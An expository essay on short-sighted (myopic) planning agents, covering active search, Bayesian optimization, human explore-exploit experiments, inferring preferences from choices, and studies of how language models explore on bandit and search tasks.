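One informative observation is enough to solve this problem, because seeing D also reveals the quality of E. The agent fails because it uses up its cutoff on steps where there is nothing to see. A planner like Curry's, which can choose when to make its expected measurements, could solve it with $M = 1$ by placing its only measurement at D's door. It would still have to work out where and when to measure, but it wouldn't have to plan for learning at every step of the walk.

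This weakness is hard to see in bandit problems because the agent never has to travel. Evans and colleagues point out that a bandit agent can investigate any unknown arm on any turn, so even with $C_m = 1$ it considers the value of every possible observation. But it considers them only one at a time, so it can still miss the value of observations that are useful only in combination.

### What a longer look ahead gains

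Looking further ahead can help a lot in *active search*, where an agent tries to find as many items of a certain kind as it can, such as fraudulent transactions or promising drug compounds, with a fixed number of queries. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example with three items. Two of them are linked, so either both are targets or neither is. Suppose the linked pair are targets with probability 0.3 and the third item is a target with probability 0.4. With two queries, a greedy agent checks the third item first and expects to find 0.7 targets. An agent that looks two steps ahead starts with one of the pair. If that item is a target, the agent checks the other one, and if not, it checks the third item. It expects to find 0.88 targets.

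On larger problems of this kind, an agent that looks even one step further ahead than another can provably beat it by any factor. For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 queries and can check items from two sources. The first is a set of 1,000 single items, each a target with probability 0.01. The second is a set of 1,000 groups of 1,000 items each. Each group has a 0.0099 probability of containing only targets, and otherwise contains none. A greedy agent checks only the single items, because 0.01 is slightly higher, and finds ten targets on average. An agent that looks two steps ahead tries one item from each group until it finds a target, then checks the rest of that group. It finds about 900 targets.

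However, the short-sighted agents in this theorem plan as if the search will end after a few queries, so they ignore later rewards as well as later observations. An update-myopic agent with $C_m = 1$ would choose correctly here. It counts the rewards from all 1,000 queries, so it expects 19.8 targets if it starts with a group and 10 if it starts with a single item.

An agent with an update cutoff can also do worse than a farsighted one by any factor, but only in a different sort of problem. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which many items together encode where something valuable is. In a simple version, one of 1,000 rooms contains a treasure that pays 1 on every visit, and the agent has 100 steps. Two cards each carry a random number from 0 to 999, and the last three digits of their sum give the number of the right room. A farsighted agent reads both cards and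 collects 98. An agent with $C_m = 1$ sees no value in reading either card, since one number alone leaves every room equally likely. It tries the rooms one by one and collects about 5 on average. The ratio grows without limit as rooms are added, and with enough cards, an agent with any fixed cutoff fails in the same way. Golovin and Krause prove that no fast algorithm can reliably do well on such problems in general, so extra foresight does not always solve them either.

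On real data, the gains from longer lookahead were much smaller. Garnett and colleagues searched a network of 38,079 scientific papers for the 2,198 that had appeared at NIPS, a machine learning conference. They averaged the results over ten searches of 500 queries each. Their agents cut off both rewards and updates at the same point.

| Steps ahead | Papers found | Time per choice | Time per choice without pruning |
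|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 0.002 seconds | – |
| 2 | 180 | 0.2 seconds | 166 seconds |
| 3 | 187 | 15 seconds | about 146 days |
| 4 | not tested | 745 seconds | about 30,500 years |

Random search would find about 29, so the greedy agent already achieved most of the improvement. Looking three steps ahead found 12% more papers than looking one step ahead but took almost 7,000 times as long per choice. Even that was possible only with a way to discard, or *prune*, papers that could not be the best next query. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much time and money a query takes. Fifteen seconds is negligible if each query is a laboratory experiment, but far too long if the agent has to choose an advertisement while a web page loads.

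Other versions of active search make lookahead even harder. If the agent must choose several items at once, it has to compare batches, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten items from a thousand. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) treats even two-step lookahead as infeasible in this case. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) considers searches where the agent can also make queries that use fewer resources but are less reliable and never count as finds. An agent that counts only the immediate reward has no reason to make these queries, but the computation needed to plan optimally still grows exponentially with the number of queries left.

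Bayesian optimization has the same trade-off. It is used to find the highest point of an unknown function from a small number of slow or expensive evaluations, such as finding the machine settings that give the best performance. Each evaluation also gives information about similar settings, so the problem resembles a bandit with a huge number of correlated arms. Evans and colleagues note that update-myopic planning works here too, and that researchers usually set $C_m = 1$ to keep the calculation manageable. They also cite GLASSES, a method that simulates the remaining evaluations so that it can account for dozens of them without planning through every possible result.

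### Using greedy choices to narrow the search

A greedy calculation can also save time without replacing the full plan. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, studied robots that gather information, such as one deciding how much effort to put into tracking a dangerous target. They number the actions from most effort to least. Under certain conditions, they can calculate two greedy choices with the optimal action somewhere between them. If the two greedy choices are the same, that action is optimal and the robot doesn't need to look ahead.

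The method is related to the reward shaping that helped the reward-myopic agent. It assigns each state a score, then adds the current state's score to the reward and subtracts the next state's discounted score. Over an infinite horizon, these changes cancel out except for the starting state's score, which no action can affect, so the optimal policy stays the same but the greedy choice changes. With one set of scores, the greedy agent never picks a higher-numbered action than the optimal agent, and with another, it never picks a lower-numbered one.

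In a tracking problem with eight states and three actions, these limits removed 26% of the belief states from a search two steps deep and 59% from one six steps deep. With 128 states and 64 actions, they ruled out about half the actions on average. With 256 states and 64 actions, Lauri and colleagues could not find suitable scores.

These conditions can be quite restrictive. The states and actions need a natural order, such as from safe to dangerous or from high effort to low, and the robot's movements and observations have to be consistent with that order. The limits also apply only to problems with an infinite horizon, so they would not help an agent with seven pulls left on a slot machine.

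All these comparisons assume that the agent's model of the world is right. If the agent has estimated its model from limited data, errors in the model can affect its choice more when it plans further ahead. Lefebvre and Durand studied this trade-off in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* and found support for the idea that shorter horizons may be better, especially when part of the world is hidden. They varied the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, so their result applies more directly to reward-myopic agents than to update-myopic ones.

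## Do people plan this way, and can an observer tell?

People plan with limited time and an imperfect model of the world, so either kind of myopia might describe them. Economists and psychologists have tested models similar to both agents, usually under other names.

### Searching as if each search were the last

Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested a model called directed cognition, in which people choose each search step as if it were their last. In one of their games, the player chooses one of three projects. The first pays 1 dollar for certain, the second pays 21 dollars with probability 0.09, and the third pays 10 dollars with probability 0.76. Before choosing, the player can pay 1 dollar to find out whether one of the two risky projects will pay out, and can then pay again to check the other.

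Directed cognition is update-myopic planning with $C_m = 1$, so the player chooses each check as if it were the last. Under that assumption, checking the second project offers an expected gain of $0.09 \times 20 - 1 = 0.80$ over the sure dollar, and checking the third offers $0.76 \times 9 - 1 = 5.84$, so the player checks the third project first. An optimal player starts with the second, because if it fails, the player can still check the third. A player who starts with the third and finds a winner has no reason to keep checking. A reward-myopic player with $C_g = 1$ would check nothing and take the sure dollar.

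The subjects, 129 Harvard undergraduates and summer school students, played ten games of this type. In five of the games, directed cognition and the optimal rule recommended different first moves. Subjects followed directed cognition on 63% of those moves and the optimal rule on 34%, so they took the sure dollar, as a greedy agent would, on only about 3%. In all five of these games, 22% of subjects followed directed cognition from start to finish, and 11% followed the optimal rule. Many moves fitted neither model. Even in the games where both models recommended the same first move, only 74% of subjects made it.

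The subjects had little reason to look for the better move, though. In the game above, starting with the second project is worth $7.11 on average and starting with the third is worth $7.03. Across the five games, the short-sighted first move loses between 2 and 10 cents. A simpler rule, starting with the project that has the highest average payoff, fits the first moves equally well. It gives the same first move as directed cognition in all ten games, so these moves don't show that anyone calculated the value of a check.

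Gabaix and colleagues ran a second experiment in which subjects chose among many goods under time pressure, and directed cognition predicted the overall pattern of their searches. But that problem was too complex to solve optimally, so the experiment couldn't show that people's searches differed from the optimal ones.

### Four slot machines and fifteen pulls

In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu tested the knowledge gradient on choices that 451 people had made at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games, dividing 15 pulls per game among four slot machines. Each pull either paid out or didn't. The machines' win probabilities came from a distribution centred on 1/2 and stayed fixed throughout each game.

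They compared the knowledge gradient with three other rules:

- The optimal policy.
- *Win-stay-lose-shift*, which repeats a machine after a win and leaves it after a loss.
- *ε-greedy*, which picks the machine with the highest estimate except on a fixed share of pulls, when it picks at random. This is roughly a reward-myopic agent with $C_g = 1$ and occasional slips.

Zhang and Yu combined each rule except win-stay-lose-shift, which keeps no estimates, with two ways of learning. One was ordinary Bayesian updating. The other was a "forgetful" version, which assumes a machine's win probability might be redrawn before any pull, so old results count for less. They fitted the models to 19 of each person's games and scored each model on how much probability it gave to the person's choices in the remaining game.

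The knowledge gradient with forgetful learning scored best. Its fitted rate of forgetting implied that people acted as if the probabilities changed about once every five pulls, although the instructions said they were fixed. The evidence for forgetting is weaker than the evidence for the planning rule. In a table of fifteen comparisons, the winning model beat forgetful ε-greedy (p = 0.0001) more clearly than it beat the knowledge gradient with ordinary learning (p = 0.048).

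People often left a machine right after winning on it, as the knowledge gradient sometimes does. This is a mistake that an optimal player who knows the probabilities are fixed never makes. Even so, the best model did not accurately predict how often people stayed after a win.

Two details make this result less decisive. The knowledge gradient gave over 90% probability to the choices of a simulated optimal player, so the two rules usually agree and relatively few choices can distinguish them. (Zhang and Yu also write that the knowledge gradient is exactly optimal with two arms, but it never chooses the unknown arm over a fixed payment of 0.7, even with a thousand trials.) To save computing time, Zhang and Yu gave the optimal model the forgetting rate they had estimated for the knowledge gradient instead of fitting it separately, which put the optimal model at a disadvantage.

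When Zhang and Yu fitted the models to each person individually, forgetful ε-greedy did nearly as well as the knowledge gradient overall, predicting the early choices better and the later ones worse. This is unexpected if people are purely update-myopic, because such an agent should care most about learning at the start. Zhang and Yu suggest that people may discount later rewards. An agent with both cutoffs, which they didn't test, could also produce the pattern. With $C_g = 5$ and $C_m = 1$, it would choose exactly as the knowledge gradient does on the last five pulls but give less weight to learning before then.

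*Cheap but Clever* (Zhang and Yu, 2013) again found that the knowledge gradient fitted best, this time with a model in which people learn from one game to the next how rewarding the machines tend to be. It used the same 451 people, so it is not an independent replication. A person with the wrong beliefs can explore at the wrong time even with perfect foresight. *Bayesian Modeling of Human Sequential Decision-Making on the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Acuña and Schrater) re-examined earlier findings that people are bad at scheduling exploration, using more realistic assumptions about what people know and how they update their beliefs.

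### One choice left or six

A greedy agent explores no more at the start of a long game than at the end. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) tested whether people explore more when they have more choices left. In their Horizon Task, a player chooses between two slot machines that give varying numbers of points. The experimenters choose the first few pulls, and the player then has either one free choice or six.

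A later paper, *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, explains how the dictated pulls help separate two kinds of exploration. In some games, the player sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other. If people pick the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, they are exploring deliberately, which psychologists call *directed* exploration. In other games, the player sees two payoffs from each machine, so both are equally familiar. If people pick the machine with the lower average more often when they have six choices left, their choices have become noisier, which is called *random* exploration. Wilson and colleagues found that both kinds increased with the longer horizon.

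The result rules out $C_g = 1$ as a general description of people, because an agent with that reward cutoff would make the same first free choice in both conditions. It doesn't rule out a slightly longer cutoff, since an agent with $C_g = 3$ would also explore more with six choices left than with one. Measuring the cutoff would require games of several lengths. The $C_g = 3$ agent, for example, would explore more with three choices left than with one, but no more with six than with three.

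The knowledge gradient predicts the directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* uses a version of the task in which each machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 points. For an agent with $C_m = 1$ that starts with no opinion about the machines, one more pull would typically shift its estimate by 5.7 points for a machine it has seen once, but by only 2.3 points for a machine it has seen three times. The agent picks the machine with the higher average when it has one choice left, but when it has six left, it picks the less familiar machine unless that machine's average is more than about 3.9 points lower.

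But the same agent doesn't explain the random exploration. When it has seen both machines equally often, it expects to learn the same amount from another pull of either. The two bonuses cancel out, so its choice depends only on the difference between the averages, however many choices remain. Adding a constant level of softmax noise wouldn't make its choices more random at longer horizons either. People therefore seem to make noisier choices when they have more time to benefit from what they find.

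Later work supports treating the two kinds of exploration separately. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting* found that people's impatience for rewards correlated only with directed exploration. This correlation doesn't establish whether impatience changes how people explore, but it suggests that an observer may have trouble telling a short horizon from a dislike of waiting.

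### Planning without updating

*Adaptive planning in human search* (Krusche, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) came closest to testing both cutoffs on the same task. In the study, 168 people played a game in which a farmer searches a large grid for potatoes. The chance of finding one on a tile is the product of a probability for its row and another for its column, so each tile gives information about many others. Harvested tiles stay empty. In the main part of the game, players had 100 moves on each map.

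Krusche and colleagues compared two models that simulate sequences of two to five moves before choosing. One updates its beliefs after each simulated result. The other samples the row and column probabilities once at the start and keeps them throughout the sequence, like an update-myopic agent with a cutoff of zero. The model without updating fitted 104 people better, and the model with updating fitted the other 64 better. Models that looked three moves ahead fitted people's choices better than those that looked two ahead, but looking further than three made no significant difference. On a second set of maps, with eight moves each, the models with and without updating fitted about equally well.

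The evidence that people look at least three moves ahead also counts against a very short reward cutoff. Comparing the models with and without updating gives much weaker evidence about update-myopia. Both models imagine random moves, so nothing the planner learns in its imagination can change what it imagines doing next, and the value of information is zero. With exact Bayesian updating, each move would get the same average score in both models, because updated estimates average out to the original ones. The small difference in fit probably comes from the approximate updating rule that Krusche and colleagues used. A better test would let the planner choose its best imagined move after each imagined result.

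### What one refusal reveals

People's planning horizons matter to anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, as social networks do when they use past choices to decide which posts and advertisements to show. According to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, methods for inferring preferences usually assume that people choose optimally apart from random noise. If people avoid an unfamiliar option because they plan only a few steps ahead, an observer who makes this assumption will mistake their short horizon for a preference.

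Evans and colleagues show in their book how an observer can consider both explanations. Leaving out the two parameters they use for hyperbolic discounting, the observer calculates

$$P(U, \alpha, b_0, C \mid \text{history}) \propto P(U, \alpha, b_0, C) \prod_i P(a_i \mid b_i, U, \alpha, C).$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility function, $\alpha$ its noise parameter, $b_0$ its initial belief and $C$ its cutoff, either $C_g$ or $C_m$. The agent's $i$-th action is $a_i$, and $b_i$ is its belief before that action, which the observer works out by updating $b_0$ on everything the agent has seen so far. The product is the probability that an agent with these properties would have made the observed choices. The observer gives more credence to a combination of properties if it makes those choices likely.

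They apply this to the chocolate problem, where the observer sees the agent choose chocolate on the first trial instead of trying the unknown arm. The observer knows the utility of champagne (20) and the agent's prior for it (0.3), but not the utility of chocolate, which could be any whole number from 0 to 19, or 25, all equally likely.

One observer assumes the agent has full foresight. Another thinks it might be reward-myopic and assigns prior probabilities of 0.4 to $C_g = 1$, 0.2 to $C_g = 2$, and 0.1 each to cutoffs of 3, 4, 6 and 10. Evans and colleagues present the results as graphs, but we can calculate the averages by hand from these priors if we ignore the tiny amount of noise in the agent's choices.

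With two trials, a farsighted agent refuses the unknown arm only if chocolate is worth more than 9.2, so a refusal leaves the values from 10 to 19, and 25, which average 15.5. With nine trials, it refuses only if chocolate is worth more than 15.9, so a refusal leaves 16 to 19, and 25, which average 19.0. The second observer must keep many lower values, because a greedy agent refuses whenever chocolate is worth more than 6.

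| Trials in the game | Utility of chocolate, assuming full foresight | Utility of chocolate, allowing reward-myopia | Expected cutoff, allowing reward-myopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 10.2 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 2.3 |

As the game gets longer, the refusal becomes harder to explain if the agent has full foresight. The first observer can explain it only by raising its estimate of how much the agent likes chocolate. The second also becomes more confident that the agent is short-sighted, so its estimate for chocolate hardly changes. With nine trials, the first observer gives a 20% probability that the agent prefers chocolate to champagne, compared with 9% for the second.

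The second observer's estimate depends heavily on its initial probabilities for the cutoffs, and it can be less accurate than the first observer's. If the agent is farsighted and values chocolate at 18, for example, the first observer's estimate is closer. Watching the rest of the game helps little, because an agent that refuses the unknown arm on the first trial will refuse it on the other eight. After nine chocolates, the first observer's estimate is still 19.0 and the second's has moved only from 15.0 to 15.2.

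### Three reasons to keep choosing chocolate

The calculation is easier than most real cases because the observer knows the agent's belief about the unknown arm. Without that knowledge, there is a third possible explanation. These three agents would all choose chocolate on every trial of a nine-trial game:

| Agent | Utility of chocolate | Believed chance of champagne | Rewards counted | When it tries the unknown arm first |
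|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 10 | 0.3 | next one only | never |
| Pessimistic | 10 | 0.05 | all | from 20 trials |
| Fond of chocolate | 17 | 0.3 | all | from 14 trials |

No amount of data from nine-trial games would separate these agents, but a few different choices would. The observer could begin with choices that end the game, where foresight makes no difference:

- **Chocolate or a 60% chance of champagne.** The gamble is worth 12, so only the agent that is fond of chocolate turns it down.
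- **The unknown arm or a 20% chance of champagne.** The gamble is worth 4. The pessimistic agent values the unknown arm at 1 and takes the gamble, while the others value the arm at 6 and choose it.

The observer could then start a game of 20 trials. The pessimistic agent and the chocolate-loving agent would both try the unknown arm, and the short-sighted agent would not. The Horizon Task uses the same logic when it compares games with one free choice to games with six. The single choice shows what people prefer when they can't use any new information, so a change in the longer game must be related to the choices still to come.

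An observer needs more than one problem to tell which kind of short-sightedness an agent has. The chocolate problem can't reveal an update cutoff, because one trial resolves all the uncertainty and an agent with $C_m = 1$ chooses as a farsighted one would. With 20 trials and chocolate worth 17, this agent tries the unknown arm, while a reward-myopic agent does so only if $C_g$ is at least 14. In the bandit with a fixed payment of 0.7 and 100 trials, the agent with $C_m = 1$ refuses the unknown arm, while a reward-myopic agent tries it if $C_g$ is at least 11. An agent that tries the unknown arm only in the first problem must therefore have $C_m = 1$, and one that tries it only in the second must have a $C_g$ between 11 and 13. This assumes that the observer knows the agent's utilities and beliefs and that the agent makes no mistakes in choosing.

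### Telling a short horizon from impatience

In an exercise, Evans and colleagues ask how the inferences would change if the agent might be a hyperbolic discounter instead of a greedy one. Suppose chocolate is worth 9, there are nine trials, and the agent is a naive discounter with $k = 2$. Compared with never trying the unknown arm, the agent values trying it now at 0.57 more and trying it on the next trial at 1.47 more. It therefore chooses chocolate and plans to explore next time. It does this on each of the first six trials, then decides that too little time is left to explore. A greedy agent with the same preferences also chooses chocolate nine times, but it never plans to explore. The observer could distinguish the two agents by asking what they expect to do next.

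Behaviour on a well-chosen problem can also separate them. Evans and colleagues simulate an observer who watches someone put off an unpleasant task for days and then do it at the deadline. With two days left, an observer who assumes optimal planning gives a probability of only 0.005 that the person will do the task at the last minute, because an optimal planner who cared about the reward would have done it on the first day. An observer who allows for naive hyperbolic discounting gives about 0.2.

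When the person finishes the task, the first observer must conclude that they valued the reward all along and made extremely noisy choices, while the second only has to raise its estimate of the reward. A reward-myopic agent wouldn't put the task off until the deadline, whatever its cutoff, so a last-minute finish is evidence for discounting rather than a short cutoff.

The first observer's mistake is a risk for any model that leaves out the actual cause of someone's behaviour, because the model has to treat that behaviour as noise. The same problem arises with human exploration. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* examines how much of the apparent randomness in people's choices is really random and how much comes from deterministic processes missing from the model. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold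 mechanism* links older adults' lower random exploration to the threshold at which they make a decision. A fitted value of $\alpha$ may therefore reflect how someone reaches a decision as well as how often they slip.

An observer may be able to learn how a person explores in one setting and use that in another. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports that measures of exploration carry over between different bandit tasks. It also reports no link between exploration and personality, which suggests that a questionnaire would be a poor substitute for watching people choose.

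### How people judge each other's choices

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so an inferred preference is hard to check against the truth. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* instead compares a model's inferences with those of human judges. Both infer an agent's preferences from its walk through a neighbourhood to a restaurant, and the model allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs.

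In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations for the agent's route. They knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and they had seen it choose the vegetarian café before. When it headed for the café but stopped at a doughnut shop on the way, they rated temptation highest. When it took a longer route around the shop, they rated avoiding temptation highest.

A second experiment left out the background information and let people write their own explanations. People now mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. An example of a false belief is that the agent might not have known a closer doughnut shop was open. The model also ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, because temptation could produce the routes only if the utilities fell within a narrow range.

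The third experiment was the most direct test of whether people infer preferences by counting choices. Fifty people saw an agent eat at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that it preferred the café, and 54% of people (27 of 50) agreed. The paper describes this as a majority and gives a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the margin for a sample of this size should be about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, about half the people didn't assume that the agent preferred the restaurant it had chosen more often.

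Agreement with human judges doesn't show that an inference is correct, since the judges may make the same mistakes as the model. The paper calls for other ways to evaluate these methods. Its experiments included no agent with a reward or update cutoff, so they don't show whether people would recognize short foresight in someone who keeps choosing the familiar option.

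## Do language models explore like short-sighted agents?

Researchers can control a language model far more closely than a human subject. They describe a bandit problem in the model's prompt, report the payoff of each choice and ask for its next choice. They can replay the same game with a different number of trials, ask the model for its estimates as it plays, and change how it is trained.

### Models that settle early

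In several 2026 experiments, models committed to an option on very little evidence. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegates work for 50 rounds to one of two peers, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, a UCB rule mostly chose the better peer. The language models settled on a peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A greedy agent that abandons the better slot machine after one loss produces the same split between runs that settle on the better option and runs that settle on the worse one.

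*Semantic Bandits* (2026) shows how much a model's exploration depends on what it expects before its first choice. The arms had either helpful or misleading names. With three arms and helpful names, Qwen3-32B tried only one arm in the first nine turns and had a regret of 0, meaning it always chose the best arm. With misleading names, it tried 1.7 arms on average and its regret was 0.79. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried 2.9 arms under misleading names and had a regret of 0.27, but with five arms it tried 2.7 and its regret rose to 0.60. Sticking to one arm was the right choice when the names were helpful, so the number of arms a model tries is by itself weak evidence of how far ahead it plans.

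In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) make a similar point about agents that search for answers to questions. They measured how similar a model's internal activity was across repeated runs, which helped predict how much its later behaviour would vary. But they warn that the measure detects stability, so it can't establish that the model committed too soon.

Stronger models can explore well in some settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The player must work out the rules by acting, and the score falls if it uses more actions than people do. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of five text versions of such games. The text versions need less visual and spatial reasoning than the originals, so a model that fails on the originals may be misreading the grids rather than exploring badly. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*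 (2026) explains that the benchmark doesn't specify whether the software connecting a model to a game should show it raw images, symbolic grids or summaries of the objects. The benchmark's public games are also a weak test of exploration, since *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that simple strategies with no reasoning could get through all 25.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) found in *Can large language models explore in-context?* that models did not explore reliably without substantial help. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on bandits with 50 trials. With ten arms, the two larger models tried 65% of the arms on average and the smallest tried 40%. They tried few new arms after the tenth trial. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

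With twenty arms, the largest models tried just 45% of them, but this wasn't necessarily a mistake. At one noise level, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 trials. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short game. The theory also predicts it, because UCB doesn't account for how few trials remain.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

A model that settles too early may count too few future rewards, expect to learn nothing from its next observations, draw the wrong conclusions from its results, or work out the right action and then take another. Each explanation predicts something different:

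| Explanation | Behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|
| It counts too few rewards | It explores no more once the announced number of trials passes its cutoff, and it ignores a known reward beyond the cutoff |
| It expects to learn nothing | It explores no more in longer games, but it will work towards a known distant reward |
| It updates its beliefs badly | Its estimates don't match the results it has seen, and its choices improve when it receives correct estimates |
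| It doesn't act on its calculation | It names the right action and takes another |

The distant reward matters because a bandit task alone can't separate the first two explanations in their simplest form. In the chocolate problem, a greedy agent and an update-myopic agent with $C_m = 0$ both compare 6 with the value of chocolate, however many trials there are. But only the update-myopic agent climbs the mountain for its distant reward.

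### Does exploration rise with the number of trials?

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, told models how many queries they had and varied the number. In one of their three tasks, the model searches a tree whose nodes have hidden values, and its score is the best value it finds. Some branches offer good values early and then level off, while others start low and rise to the best values in the tree. These are some of the scores on one tree, as a share of the maximum:

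| Model | 36 queries | 48 queries | 60 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Simple search rule | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The simple rule picks nodes at random but favors those whose parent had a high value. It beat every model at every budget, and tests on 50 versions of each task showed the same overall pattern. The much smaller Qwen model beat GPT-5 on this tree, and reasoning mode made GPT-5 mini worse, so general ability alone doesn't determine how well a model explores here.

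The tasks contain traps by design, and a farsighted agent with no reason to expect traps could fall into them too. We also can't tell from the scores whether the models planned differently for a longer game. A model that explored the same way regardless of the game's length would usually find something better in 60 queries than in 36, just because it gets more tries. A better test would tell the model that the game lasts either 36 or 60 queries, then compare its first 36 queries in each case.

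JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't involve telling the model to look further ahead. The first splits the budget among separate runs and keeps the best result. They prove that this can't improve on the best single run in their tasks, yet it helped the models. The second periodically replaces the full history with a summary, which also helped. A short horizon doesn't readily explain why the summary helped, since the number of remaining queries stays the same. The benefit of separate runs is less informative, because any agent that gets stuck in different places on different runs would gain from starting again.

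The Horizon Task controls for the extra tries in longer games by comparing only people's first free choice, made with either one or six choices left. *CogBench* (2024) adapts the task for language models and counts a choice of the less familiar machine as directed exploration. But a model might favour that machine for another reason, such as the order in which the prompt lists the two, so researchers still need to compare the two game lengths. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) ran the task at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Changing the temperature, like adding softmax noise, doesn't make a model look further ahead.

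Exploring early in a game is weaker evidence of foresight. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models explored more than people at the start of a four-armed bandit and less towards the end. A farsighted agent would shift this way, but so would a model with a habit of trying a few things first. When the payoffs drifted, so that old information went out of date, even models that reason before answering showed almost no directed exploration, and their choices were more random than people's.

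A model might also plan well for the wrong number of steps. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict repeatedly how much more of their budget a task would need. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this (a correlation of about 0.35). An agent that underestimates how many steps it has left may explore like a short-sighted one, even if it counts every reward it expects to receive.

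### Does the model learn from what it sees?

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, distinguished how well players choose evidence from how well they use it. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the one it thinks is biased. Some buttons are temporarily unavailable during these rounds. The presses earn nothing, so the player never has to give up reward for information.

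To score a player, they first calculate how often an ideal reasoner would name the right button from the evidence that player collected. Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time, and the player's sampling loss is how far the ideal reasoner's success rate falls below that. The player's inference loss is how far its own success rate falls below the ideal reasoner's.

| Player | Sampling loss (percentage points) | Inference loss (percentage points) |
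|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People and models have similar total losses, but people lose more by misreading their evidence (inference loss) and models lose more by collecting the wrong evidence (sampling loss). In the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, it cut inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. The open model gpt-oss-20b even wrote more reasoning before each press than before its final answer.

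The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one. The models did this less often than people, but this sampling error is not a case of settling too early. Suppose the first press, on button A, shows red. The probability that A is biased rises from 25% to 37.5%. Pressing A again raises the player's expected chance of success to 44.2%, while pressing B leaves it at 37.5%, because no result would make B more likely than A to be the biased button. An update-myopic agent with $C_m = 1$ can make this calculation, so it would also press A.

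An agent that expected to learn nothing would have no reason to prefer any button. A reward-myopic agent would also have no reason until the final answer came within its cutoff, so its presses should improve near the end of the game. Guiomar and colleagues can't test this prediction with the model of behaviour they fitted, because it assumes that every player follows the evidence more closely as the rounds go by.

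Poor updating explains more of the failure when models don't reason at length. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost independently of the evidence. After 15 rounds, the button it named had a 52% probability of being the right one, given what it had seen, compared with 80% when it reasoned at length. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) also finds slow learning and nearly deterministic choice on two-armed bandits. A player like this stays with its early favourite however many trials are left. Raising the temperature changed how the choices looked but not this strategy. In one of these bandits, both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, so rigidity didn't lower the models' expected reward there.

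Schmied and colleagues tested the opposite remedy, supplying evidence by making the models try every arm once at the start. The largest Gemma 2 model then almost matched UCB. It could evidently use results well enough, so its main difficulty on those bandits was getting them.

### Knowing the right action and taking another

The same study tested whether a model would carry out a calculation it had already done. The prompt told the largest Gemma 2 model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute each arm's score and act on the result. It identified the arm with the highest score 87% of the time. Even then, it chose that arm in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the second figure.)

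A short planning horizon can't explain this. The instructions specified how much to explore, and the model only had to name the arm at the top of its own list. The familiar arm may sometimes have been the better choice when few trials were left, but picking it still went against the instructions.

Schmied and colleagues found a simpler cause in the smallest model, which tended to copy the most frequent action in its history. When they filled that history with repetitions of a single action, the model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, whatever its reward. The largest model did so 14% of the time. An observer who saw only the choices could mistake this copying for a strong preference or a very short horizon.

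Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured beliefs and actions separately in gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a maze. They trained simple classifiers to recover the model's location and other facts from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is how much less valuable a move is than the best move, judged by the model's apparent beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the recovered beliefs became less precise. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

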